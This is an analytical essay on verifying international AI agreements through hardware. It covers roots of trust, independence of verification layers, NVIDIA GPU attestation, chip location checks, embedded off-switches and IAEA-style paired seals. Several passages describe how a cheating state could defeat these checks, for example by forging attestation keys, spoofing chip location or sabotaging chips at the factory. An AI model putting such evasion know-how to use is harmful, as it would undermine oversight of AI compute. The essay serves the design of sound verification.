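# Defence in depth without a single root of trust in AI hardware verification

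## Roots of trust, layers and the chance of undetected cheating

AI hardware verification means checking what an operator has done with the AI chips in its data centre without relying on the operator's word. Much of the research concerns international agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a state may be unwilling to limit its own advanced AI if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same, since acting alone could leave it weaker.

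The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues that chips are convenient to check because they are physical and countable, while data and algorithms are easily copied. Few factories make advanced chips, it adds, and the most capable models need very large numbers of them. The brief also reports that experts disagree on whether rival states could rely on verification mechanisms in the hardware. Optimists estimate that this would take two years and some tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible.

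### Two states and one data centre

Suppose two rival states agree to run only approved AI models, even for internal use. A model is approved if it passes a standard set of tests. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, lists a rule like this among those the United States and China might negotiate.

A state may want to know whether the AI chips in another state's data centre run only approved models. Its own engineers could inspect the machines' memory and logs, but they would also obtain the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the training data, customers' private messages and perhaps military work. The openness that would demonstrate compliance therefore makes the inspected state less secure, which Harack, Trager and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff in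 *Verification for International AI Governance*.

The prover is the party that operates the hardware and must show that it follows the rules, and the verifier is the party that checks. In a reciprocal agreement, each state is both. As a worst case, Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules in secret, and that the verifier is a similar alliance that wants to steal the prover's secrets. A monitoring device that the verifier built could therefore be used to spy on the prover from inside its building, while one that the prover built could report whatever the prover wants.

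Cankaya's design tries to get evidence out of the building without revealing secrets. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link for recording or checking, sits on the cables that carry data to and from the chips. The tap runs the copied traffic through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from the string or find different data that give the same string. The verifier receives only these strings, signed by the tap, and the prover keeps the data. Each string is a commitment, which makes later changes to the data detectable without revealing them.

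At any later time, the verifier can pick some of the hashes (a random sample is enough) and demand the data behind them. The prover feeds the data into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility. These computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the claimed computation, and output little more than a verdict. The prover fails the challenge outright if it cannot produce the data or if the data have a different hash. A different result from the rerun is more ambiguous, because it may mean a false claim or a technical fault.

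A commitment shows that the data have not changed since the prover or the tap committed to them, but not that they were true to begin with. Harack and colleagues warn that a store of committed records could contain a lie if nobody ever opens a random or targeted part of it. Opening some of it helps only if the tap captured all the traffic and hashed what it captured, so it matters a great deal who built the tap.

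Evidence can also come from attestation, in which the device itself produces a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. The chip signs with a secret key it holds, and the verifier checks the signature remotely. This would be very convenient for the two states, since a chip could attest that it had loaded a model on the approved list and disclose nothing else, but the verifier has to trust the chip. Harack and colleagues judge such signatures fast enough for use at scale, which they do not say of the more robust cryptographic proofs that a given model produced a given output.

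### What rests on a root of trust

Trust in a chip depends on trust in its root of trust, the component, key or supplier that the verifier assumes is trustworthy and on which later checks depend. The National Academies' *Appendix D* (2025), a glossary, describes it as a small component that typically holds the long-term secrets a system needs to attest to its properties. AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian information security glossary, gives a definition from the standard ISO/IEC 11889, which says the component must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour.

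A single root of trust is a risky basis for a treaty. Suppose the two states rely on attestation alone and every chip comes from one manufacturer. If the prover's government obtains the signing keys or pressures the manufacturer, its chips can run forbidden models while issuing validly signed statements that they are running approved ones. The verifier could not detect this by checking signatures. *Roots of Trust*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, makes the general point that a vulnerability in one underlying component can compromise every security mechanism that relies on it.

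The trusted computing base (TCB) is broader than the root of trust. It includes all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. The root of trust may be a tiny part of a chip, but the TCB behind the claim "this chip ran only approved models" also includes the firmware, the operating system and the memory protection. Harack and colleagues add the supply chain and physical access to the machine. They argue that if a competent state has unrestricted physical access to the hardware, nobody should rely on any control inside it. The controls might withstand such a state, but this is not guaranteed.

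A smaller trusted computing base gives an attacker less to exploit, and Cankaya wants taps so minimal that they run no software at all. But even a simple circuit can be sabotaged. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only the distribution of impurities in the silicon, which adds no gates, leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. He concludes that the field should give up on processors that both states could trust. Each party would instead unilaterally trust a device that it had made or vetted itself, and assurance would come from comparing the outputs of these devices. The optical parts that carry data between the devices are different, because fused glass fibres contain no logic and both sides can inspect them.

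### Copies, kinds and independence

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not bring disaster. Nuclear engineers have used the idea for decades, though according to an article in NEI Magazine it "has eluded precise definition". Lecture slides from ICTP, a physics centre in Trieste, quote a usable statement of it from nuclear safety: properly implemented, defence in depth ensures that no single technical, human or organisational failure could lead to harm. The same passage requires the different levels to be independently effective.

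In AI verification, the corresponding unit is the verification layer, a set of mechanisms meant to give evidence of compliance without relying on the other layers. Baker and colleagues propose six layers and call them "largely independent". The qualifier matters because showing that layers would fail separately is much harder than counting them.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* uses alarm clocks to distinguish redundancy, diversity and independence. A person with an important appointment sets several clock radios. This is redundancy, or more copies of one mechanism, and a single power cut silences them all. Replacing some of the radios with a wind-up clock, a battery-powered phone and a call from a friend adds diversity, so a power cut no longer silences every alarm. But the person may have set every alarm for seven in the evening by mistake, and the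 friend may live in another time zone. Independence means that the mechanisms share no point of failure, and it requires a further step, such as having family members set some of the alarms.

Three identical taps from one factory on the same data-centre link are redundant. They protect against a dead laser or a loose connector, but give almost no protection against a prover that has found a flaw in that model of tap, since the same attack works on all three. Replacing two of them with a power meter and attestation from the chips makes the system diverse. But if all three report through one computer with one signing key, or one contractor installs them all, a single compromise defeats all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

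Electropedia's *diversity* (2014), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, describes diversity as a defence against this kind of failure. Diversity is meant to produce independence, but whether it has done so in a given system is a question of fact. Cankaya says that when computers check one another's results, the scheme depends on their not having the same vulnerabilities, so they need independently sourced components and should not share much code or architecture.

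Harack and colleagues also distinguish two ways of combining mechanisms. In compound verification, one mechanism covers another's weakness. For example, guards and cameras might monitor a chip from the factory to the data centre to prevent tampering with the key inside it. This makes the chip's attestation more credible but provides no separate evidence of which models ran. In parallel verification, each mechanism could expose the violation on its own. Layering looks attractive because multiplying the layers' individual chances of missing a violation gives a small number, but only parallel mechanisms justify that calculation.

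### Multiplying the chances of a miss

Suppose the prover runs a forbidden model, and three layers could each reveal it. They miss the violation with chances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. One alarm is enough to expose the prover, so the violation stays hidden only if all three miss it. If the layers fail independently, the chance of that is the product:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006

Together, the layers would let through six violations in a thousand, compared with a hundred for the best single layer. Harack and colleagues make the same calculation for two mechanisms (0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01), on the condition that the mechanisms are fully independent.

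The condition carries the whole result. Write M₁, M₂ and M₃ for the events that each layer misses the violation. What always holds is

P(all miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × P(M₃ given M₁ and M₂)

If the layers are independent, a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the others miss, so the conditional chances are simply 0.2 and 0.3. Without independence, they can be anything up to 1. If whatever makes the best layer miss always makes the other two miss as well, the chance that all three miss is 0.1, nearly seventeen times the product, and the two extra layers add no protection. The verifier could not discover this by testing each layer alone, because the separate miss rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 whether or not the layers are independent.

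A component that several safety systems share is a greater weakness against a deliberate opponent than against random faults, such as those in a power plant, because a prover that wants to cheat will look for it. The Knight–Leveson experiment gives some evidence on how far separately built systems fail together even when nobody is attacking them.

Multiplying the layers' chances of missing a violation also assumes that the violation happens where the layers can detect it. Harack and colleagues imagine a flawless system that covers 80% of the prover's chips and ask how worried the verifier should be about the rest. If a forbidden model runs on an unmonitored chip, these layers are certain to miss it, however many there are. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage the prover could do with a fifth of its hardware, which Harack and colleagues treat as a political question.

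More layers also bring more false alarms. If each of three independent layers wrongly signals a violation in 1% of inspections, at least one will do so in about 3%. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day. At that volume, an error rate of one in a million would still produce at least one false alarm a day on average.

### An opponent that wants to stay hidden

Whether 0.006, or even 0.1, is good enough depends on the opponent. Cryptographers had long worked with two kinds. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may do anything. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) proposed a kind in between, the covert adversary. The paper is about secure computation, in which parties that distrust one another compute a joint result from private inputs. But Aumann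 and Lindell were also thinking of business, politics and diplomacy, where they argued that a party may be willing to cheat but unable to accept the embarrassment of being caught.

Their definition quantifies the risk of exposure with a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1. If an adversary's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × p. The requirement scales with p because an adversary that behaves honestly 99 times in 100 can be caught at most once in 100, so no protocol could promise to catch it half the time. The definition also requires the protocol itself to detect cheating, so it is not enough for the cheater's behaviour to differ from honest behaviour only on average. In a coin-tossing protocol, for example, a party that makes heads come up twice as often as tails is cheating, but no single toss proves it.

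Accepting a high chance of detection in place of a guarantee saves a great deal of work. In one of Aumann and Lindell's protocols, a party sends several encrypted copies of a computation. The other party opens all but one to see whether they are correct, and uses the one that remains. With ℓ copies, a single doctored copy escapes inspection with chance 1/ℓ. A separate precaution splits each input bit into m random shares, and the deterrence factor comes out as

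ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2^(1−m))

Three copies and three shares give ε = 1/2, and ten of each give ε of about 0.9. A protocol with ε = 1/2 is only a constant factor slower than the classic protocol that assumes semi-honest parties.

Cankaya applies the model to treaties between states. An open attacker can keep trying until the defender fails once, but a prover that needs to stay hidden is exposed by its own first failure. If a detector has a one in twenty chance of catching each violation, and the prover needs fifty independent violations, the chance that at least one is detected is about 92%.

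### When imperfect layers are enough

Aumann and Lindell note that a covert adversary weighs the risk of being caught against the benefits of cheating. Cankaya condenses this into a condition. Cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

A cheater who is caught could face sanctions, the collapse of the agreement or the rival's return to an unrestricted race. The table uses arbitrary units and the three layers from above, which have chances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of missing the cheating.

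| Case | Chance of detection | Cost of being caught | Expected gain | Chance × cost | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest layer alone | 0.7 | 100 | 20 | 70 | Yes |
| Three independent layers | 0.994 | 100 | 20 | 99.4 | Yes |
| Same layers, weak penalty | 0.994 | 10 | 20 | 9.94 | No |
| Same layers, very large gain | 0.994 | 100 | 500 | 99.4 | No |
| Same layers, gain close to the cost | 0.994 | 100 | 95 | 99.4 | Yes |
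| As above, but the layers fail together | 0.9 | 100 | 95 | 90 | No |

When the gain from cheating is moderate and the penalty is serious, one layer that misses three violations in ten is enough to deter it, and the other two are backups. When the penalty is weak or the gain is enormous, even perfect detection would not deter cheating, because the expected penalty (the chance of detection times the penalty) can never exceed the full penalty. Whether the layers fail independently decides the outcome only in the last two rows, where the gain and the penalty are close. An agreement about frontier AI could well be such a case, or a worse one, if one side believes that a secret lead would be decisive.

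The condition treats the gain as something the cheater keeps even when the verifier catches it. Aumann and Lindell compare a weaker and a stronger form of their definition on this very point, and remark that bank robbery would be less risky if robbers who were caught could keep the money. If detection wipes out the gain, the cheater profits only when it escapes, and the condition becomes

chance of detection × cost of being caught > chance of escape × gain

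Under this version, the three independent layers easily deter cheating for a gain of 500, because the expected penalty of 99.4 is far more than the expected gain of 0.006 × 500 = 3. They would deter it until the gain reached about 16,600. A verifier therefore has good reason to want to detect a forbidden model early, since a prover caught late keeps whatever the model has already produced.

Deterrence can also fail after a successful detection. Cankaya observes that a mismatched hash may result from deliberate evasion, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a mistake in the checking software. If the prover expects to pass off an anomaly as a malfunction, detection does little to deter it. In the second row of the table, if only one accusation in ten is upheld, the expected penalty falls from 99.4 to 9.94, below the gain of 20. Treating every anomaly as a violation would be no better, since false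 accusations would soon make the agreement collapse. Aumann and Lindell's model avoids this problem by requiring that honest parties announce cheating only when it has happened, but real hardware does not guarantee this. Cankaya wants extensive testing beforehand to learn what ordinary errors look like, and an agreed procedure of escalating disclosure that ends in a finding of either fault or malice, but he does not specify what the procedure would contain.

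The prover partly controls the chance of detection. Cankaya points out that a state can build a replica of the monitoring system, rehearse attacks on it in private, and then use only those that have proved reliable. He still thinks cheating would be difficult, since the attack has to get past every layer at once, on every attempt. But deterrence depends on the miss rate for the best attack the prover has found, which may be considerably higher than the rate the verifier finds in its own tests.

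## Security built into the chip: NVIDIA attestation and the embedded off-switch

For the two states in the example, the cheapest evidence would come from the AI chips, since the prover has already bought them and sending a signed statement costs almost nothing. Baker and colleagues count security features in the chip as one of their six layers. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, already sells chips that support attestation. It added the feature so that customers could run sensitive work on rented machines without exposing it to their owner, which is called confidential computing.

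NVIDIA has published only an outline of how this works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the rest for the H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI computing). It combines NVIDIA's patents and open-source driver code with recordings of communication between the software and the chip.

### From the fused key to the final check

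In the factory, each chip gets a secret number called the device identity key, which is stored in tiny fuses in the silicon. Nobody can change the key later, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. NVIDIA issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. The verifier has to trust that NVIDIA and the factory did not keep a copy of the secret key or put it into a second device.

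In secure boot, the chip starts with code that nobody can alter, and each component checks the signature on the next component's firmware before running it. Some boards also carry a separate controller, made by the company Microchip, which checks the earliest firmware a second time. NVIDIA signs the firmware, so secure boot shows that it came from NVIDIA but not that it is harmless. The Microchip controller doesn't give the verifier a second root of trust. NVIDIA (2026) states that the certificates of all such external controllers lead back to an NVIDIA root certificate, and that it does not support root certificates from anyone else.

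The chip then hashes its firmware and settings to produce what attestation calls measurements. It combines some of these with its fused secret to derive another key, the attestation key, so a chip with altered firmware would have a different key. The verifier has to trust the chip's circuits at this step, because a sabotaged chip could hash the approved firmware and run something else.

To request a report, the verifier's side sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip returns 64 measurement records and its driver and firmware versions, all signed with the attestation key. Because the signed report includes the nonce, the prover can't pass off an old report as a new one.

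A checking program then uses a chain of five certificates to verify that the attestation key belongs to a real chip. The device identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key, and an NVIDIA authority signs the one for the device identity key. Above these are a certificate for the chip model and NVIDIA's self-signed root certificate. The program uses its own stored copy of the root, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. *GPU Claims*, part of NVIDIA's technical documentation, describes a nonce in this exchange too, which prevents anyone from replaying an answer given before a certificate was revoked.

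Finally, the program compares the chip's measurements with reference values, which NVIDIA calls "golden" measurements. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes two ways to do this, through NVIDIA's cloud service or with a program on the customer's own machine. A rival state would presumably prefer to use its own machine, but it would still depend partly on NVIDIA. Intel (2026), whose attestation service can use such a local program, notes that the program gets the reference values and the revocation status from NVIDIA.

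### The host processor's maker

The GPU relies on a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off part of the host computer. The host's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the computer's owner can't read it. Intel says that a GPU by itself is not a complete trusted environment and that trust in it depends on the host processor. Gu and colleagues likewise conclude that an attacker who compromises the confidential virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection as well.

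The newer Blackwell chips keep this arrangement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a remote party checking a signed statement from an Intel processor together with NVIDIA's report on the GPU.

The host matters more under a treaty than in the cloud. A cloud customer chooses the software inside the confidential virtual machine, but under a treaty the prover would choose it. The GPU's report covers firmware and settings but does not identify the AI model, so any claim that an approved model ran has to come from software in the virtual machine. The verifier uses the host processor's signature to identify that software.

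Intel's attestation service checks the host and NVIDIA's checks the GPU, so although Intel describes them as two independent verifiers, they don't provide independent evidence of the same fact. If the prover has a 2% chance of subverting each service, and subverting either is enough to falsify the combined claim, the chance of a false claim is about 4%. It would be 0.04% if each service independently checked the whole claim. Academic work since 2025 has undermined attestation on current server hardware, and Gu and colleagues list recently discovered flaws in Intel's and AMD's protected modes.

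### Chip location checks

Attestation does not reveal where a chip is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. The United States wants to know where chips are mainly because smugglers have taken restricted ones to China. A treaty verifier would also want to know, since a chip that has left a declared data centre may be running in a secret one.

The usual proposal for verifying a chip's location is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a trusted server at a known place that sends the signal, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

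CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported on 30 November 2026 that NVIDIA would require certain overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a provider has and where they are. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA also plans to inspect customers' sites in person. It has not disclosed any penalties for noncompliance, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

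This is a company's condition of sale, which US law did not yet require. The Chip Security Act, which would require a way of knowing where exported chips are, was still a bill in mid-November 2026. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reported that the Senate was considering it for the annual defence bill. The Act would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies or a signal from the chip. In early December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reported that politicians were still urging that the defence bill include export limits.

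The location checks appear to depend on the same keys as the rest of attestation. When NVIDIA was developing the feature, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that it used the GPU's confidential-computing functions and the communication delay to NVIDIA's servers. If Fleet Intelligence works this way, the delay measures the distance to whatever device holds the key. A prover that could copy a chip's key to a device near the server could make the chip appear to be there.

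### One key hierarchy

A verifier's checks on a chip's firmware, its location and the model it loaded are not independent if all three accept the chip's signature as proof of identity, because a prover that can forge the signature defeats them together. The damage from a stolen key depends on the key's place in the hierarchy. With the key of one chip, the prover can impersonate that chip until NVIDIA revokes its certificate. With a signing key near the top, it could create certificates for any number of chips that do not exist. Control over the reference values would let altered firmware pass on every real chip. The verifier would ask NVIDIA whether anything was wrong, which is little help if NVIDIA itself has been compromised or coerced.

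The earlier calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that the prover can forge signatures in NVIDIA's hierarchy. Suppose that when it cannot, the three checks fail independently with the same chances as before: 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Then

P(all miss) = q + (1 − q) × 0.006

With q = 0.05, the chance of a miss is about 0.056, more than nine times the 0.006 that the verifier would get by multiplying the separate miss rates. Even if the three checks were otherwise perfect, the chance would fall only to 0.05. The verifier would do better to add an independent power meter that misses three violations in ten, which would cut the chance to about 0.017. Nobody has a good estimate of q, but this result doesn't depend on the exact figure. Once q is larger than the product of the separate miss rates, further checks based on the same signature add little.

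The value of q also depends on which state is the prover. If the United States were the prover, China would be relying on signatures from an American company, which Cankaya's worst case puts on the prover's side. If China were the prover and used NVIDIA chips, the verifier's side would hold the root of trust. That might suit the United States, but China would have reason to fear spying. According to TRT World, China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which the company denies.

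### Physical access

Under a treaty, the prover has the chips in its own building. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model (the set of attacks its designers planned for) assumes that an opponent with this access may control the host's software, manipulate the traffic between the processors and physically remove the GPU. The model excludes more sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections or memory inside.

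Gu and colleagues explain that modern packaging makes these attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This should reassure a cloud customer whose data are on one particular GPU more than it reassures a verifier, because a state with tens of thousands of identical chips can ruin many of them while it learns how to open one.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing is probably enough to begin with. He cites a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran code on private data from more than one organisation, and each side could inspect the code. He considers the technology suitable for commercial models and other work of low to medium sensitivity. But its designers did not build it to withstand the great powers, as the two-state agreement would require, and he thinks it might be foolhardy to bet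 against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it.

### Why a rival's chip is hard to trust

A rival state also has reason to doubt a chip that nobody has tampered with since it left the factory. Most chip designers no longer own factories, and NIST notes that they rely on offshore foundries, especially for the most advanced chips. It lists the insertion of hidden malicious circuits, called Trojans, among the resulting risks. *InterPUF* (2026), a paper on securing chips assembled from several smaller pieces, adds two more sources of risk, the companies that sell ready-made circuit designs and those that supply the pieces. When one firm specified, designed and fabricated a chip itself, a customer had only that firm to assess. A verifier now has to consider many organisations in several countries, some of which the prover may influence.

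A state that suspects a backdoor in an NVIDIA chip would have difficulty ruling it out by examining the finished product. Gu and colleagues had a working H100 but could not determine which of its security processors produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA identifies one in a talk and another in its patents. They also found 1,042 register fields that the host could still read when the chip was in its protected mode, and NVIDIA does not publish what each register does. Neither finding is evidence of a backdoor.

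Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examine threats to chips from design through manufacture. They conclude that no single existing countermeasure provides sufficient protection, so they recommend defence in depth within the supply chain, with the strictest assurance for the chips where a successful attack would matter most. Neutral third parties would do the checking, using methods of sharing data without exposing trade secrets to help overcome the industry's secrecy.

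This would make the verifier less dependent on the chip's maker, but the verifier would then have to trust the third party and the records the factory supplies. The approach would also do little for chips already in data centres, since nobody collected this evidence when they were made.

### Thousands of licence checks on one chip

The attestation system concentrates trust in a few security processors on each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the security over the whole chip instead. The design places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the circuits that do the computing. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and performs it only with a recent licence.

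The block works as follows:

1. It keeps a counter, the usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers up.
2. It generates a random 128-bit nonce and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid for that nonce alone and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuitry and, if it is valid, raises the allowance.
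5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working.

The default is off because a shutdown command cannot reliably reach a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an old one at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. The block stores only a public key, so an attacker who examines the chip finds no secret.

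A block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks come to 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Someone who wants to run the chip without a licence has to disable the blocks without damaging the operations they control. Suppose an attack works on any one block 99.9% of the time, and the attacker has to defeat all 10,000. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting through them all is

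0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000, and the attacker then has to start again on the next chip. Petrie's goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret non-state project with a budget of perhaps a billion dollars. He calls resistance to a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession the "ambitious" version of the threat model.

An attestation system can at best report what a chip is doing, and a chip that the prover moves to a secret data centre sends no reports. An off-switch would stop that chip once its allowance ran out. The Chip Security Act would only locate chips, not disable them. According to Infobae, Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence.

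But a licence shows only that the authoriser allowed the chip to run. In the two-state example, a licensed chip could still run a forbidden model. Petrie leaves it to future work to tie licences to particular model weights or to have the blocks log what they have allowed.

### What the redundancy covers

The calculation above assumed that each attempt on a block succeeds or fails independently. That assumption is reasonable for physical tampering, because the attacker has to edit or disturb thousands of separate circuits. But if all the blocks share a design flaw, an attacker who can exploit it can defeat 10,000 blocks as easily as one, as with the three identical taps.

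| Failure | What thousands of blocks add | Other defences in Petrie's design |
|---|---|---|
| Physical tampering with single blocks | A great deal, as the attacker must repeat it on each block | Security circuits placed right beside the ones they control; sensors for induced errors |
| A flaw in the block design or the signature algorithm | Nothing if all the blocks are alike | Several block designs with different algorithms |
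| Sabotage during design or manufacture | Little, as the same factory makes every block | Audits of the design; taking apart a sample of chips |
| Theft of the licence key | Nothing, as every block accepts the forged licences | Several parties needed to sign; different keys for different batches of chips |
| A route for data that passes no block | Nothing | An audit of the chip's layout |

Petrie would mix several kinds of block on each chip so that they do not all share the same flaws. Some would replace random nonces with a counter in permanent memory, so that a faulty random number generator could not defeat them. Others would use a secret key shared with the authoriser, in case quantum computers break the usual signatures. A third kind would use no cryptography. It would hold 10,000 secret bits and accept only licences containing the 50 that the nonce picks out. An attacker who can forge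 signatures would still have to defeat the blocks that do not use them. However, blocks with shared secrets would reintroduce something for an attacker to extract, and the need to trust a facility to load the secrets honestly.

The mixed blocks still come from one factory. Suppose the prover has arranged for 10,000 chips in a fleet of a million to leave the factory with disabled blocks. If the verifier takes apart 300 chips at random, the chance of picking no altered chips is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 1,000 altered chips, the chance would be about 74%. The verifier would also have to recognise the alteration, and Cankaya's example of sabotage through impurities in the silicon suggests that an image might not show it. If the factory put a flaw into every chip, any sample would contain it, but the verifier would have no clean chip for comparison.

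Control of the licence key is a political problem as well as a technical one. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, so that one stolen key would not be enough, but he does not settle who these parties would be. If both states had to sign, neither could secretly license its own forbidden work, but each could shut down the other's data centres by refusing. If either signature were enough, neither state could block the other, but each could again license forbidden work in secret.

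This redundancy also makes accidental shutdowns more likely, because every block has to work. If one block in a million is faulty, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks will have at least one. Petrie thinks chip designers can manage this with the methods they already use for other circuits. He is more cautious about timing, because designing and making new hardware takes years, and replacing the chips already in use takes even longer. Operators who keep their data centres off the internet for security may also object to sending out about 10 kilobytes with each round of nonces.

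### Open and jointly made designs

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposal to put a separate security processor on each AI device, which would produce verifiable claims about how the AI chip has been used and how it can be used in future. Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* how rival states could come to trust such a device. They doubt that existing commercial designs would be good enough, because chip companies plan for less determined opponents and rush to release products before competitors, and most buyers can't judge the security of what they buy.

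They propose instead using open designs that experts from every side can examine, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open projects for roots of trust in chips, and seL4, a small operating-system core. These projects have modest budgets, which governments could easily increase. Ammann and Dalrymple similarly call for an open research programme with public backing in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*.

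With an open design, the verifier no longer has to take the maker's word for what the circuits are supposed to do. But it may still contain a weakness that its designers put there on purpose. Aarne and Petrie cite the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards in this way. They suggest that the rival states could design the device together and justify every choice to one another, so that a choice with no good justification would stand out. This would make a weakness harder to hide, although it relies on the reviewers being as skilled as whoever hid it. An open design also doesn't show that the factory followed it, so Aarne and Petrie want international oversight of production as well.

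Aarne and Petrie propose using two security processors for states that cannot cooperate even this far. Each of two rival blocs would make one to the same specification, every output would have to pass through both, and the device would lock if they disagreed. A false claim would then get through only if both processors failed in the same way. A few working systems already spread trust over chips from several makers in a similar way. Countries outside the two blocs could rely on the device as long as they believed the blocs would not collude. The cost of security might rise from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip, which Aarne and Petrie think would be bearable.

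Something still has to compare the two processors' outputs, and both blocs have to trust the enclosure that protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for its rival's chips, since it has a strong incentive to make them hard to open. They would not extend this exchange to the security processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips. They expect the enclosure to need the most new work. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program or circuit design is correct, but they have much weaker methods for judging whether an enclosure will reveal that someone has opened it.

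## Nuclear inspection: paired seals and jointly checked electronics

Nuclear inspectors have dealt for decades with how to tell whether somebody has opened an enclosure, the problem that Aarne and Petrie expect to need the most new work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors count and measure the material, but they cannot stay at every site, so a fuel store they measured in spring could be half empty by autumn.

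Between visits, the IAEA relies on containment and surveillance. Containment means the walls, vessels and lids that make the material hard to reach, usually with seals that show whether anyone has opened them. Surveillance means cameras and other instruments that record movement. Both are meant to maintain what the agency calls continuity of knowledge. If nothing has disturbed the material since the last measurement, inspectors can rely on that measurement and repeat less of the work.

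### Two devices on each path

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary describes several ways of arranging the devices. In a single system, at least one device covers each plausible path by which a state could remove material, and the agency can back up that device with a similar one. In a dual system, two devices cover each path, and they must be functionally independent and "not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". The glossary's examples are two different types of seal, or seals plus surveillance.

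The two conditions rule out different weaknesses. Two cameras on one power supply are not functionally independent, because one power cut stops both. Two identical seals on a lid may be functionally independent, but they have a common tampering mode, like the identical taps, because someone who has learned to open and reclose one can defeat both. The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary still gives the reasons for using dual measures, but its entry no longer states these conditions.

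The agency normally uses dual systems where the material is difficult to verify again, and its own sampling formula shows how much work they can save. Suppose a store has N containers, and a state would have to empty at least D of them to get enough material for a weapon. If the inspectors accept a chance β of missing the theft, the number they have to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

According to a study of long-term fuel storage by the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, the IAEA typically aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, most often with a probability of 95%. In a store of 200 containers, inspectors need to check 52 if a state would have to empty ten to collect that much, and 190 if a single container holds enough. Some dry storage casks hold dozens of fuel assemblies in a welded canister, so checking nearly every cask every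 few months would be a great burden.

### A sealed silo and a camera

Argonne describes the arrangements at Embalse, a nuclear power plant in Argentina that moves its spent fuel from a pool into storage silos. Radiation detectors track each basket of fuel to the silo and confirm that it has gone in. Once a silo is full, the IAEA seals the plug on top, and cameras watch the storage area.

A metal seal and a camera cover the path out through the plug of a full silo. A thief would have to open the seal without leaving a trace and keep the crane and crew out of the recorded pictures. Skill with seals would not help with the camera. A power cut might stop the camera but would not affect the seal.

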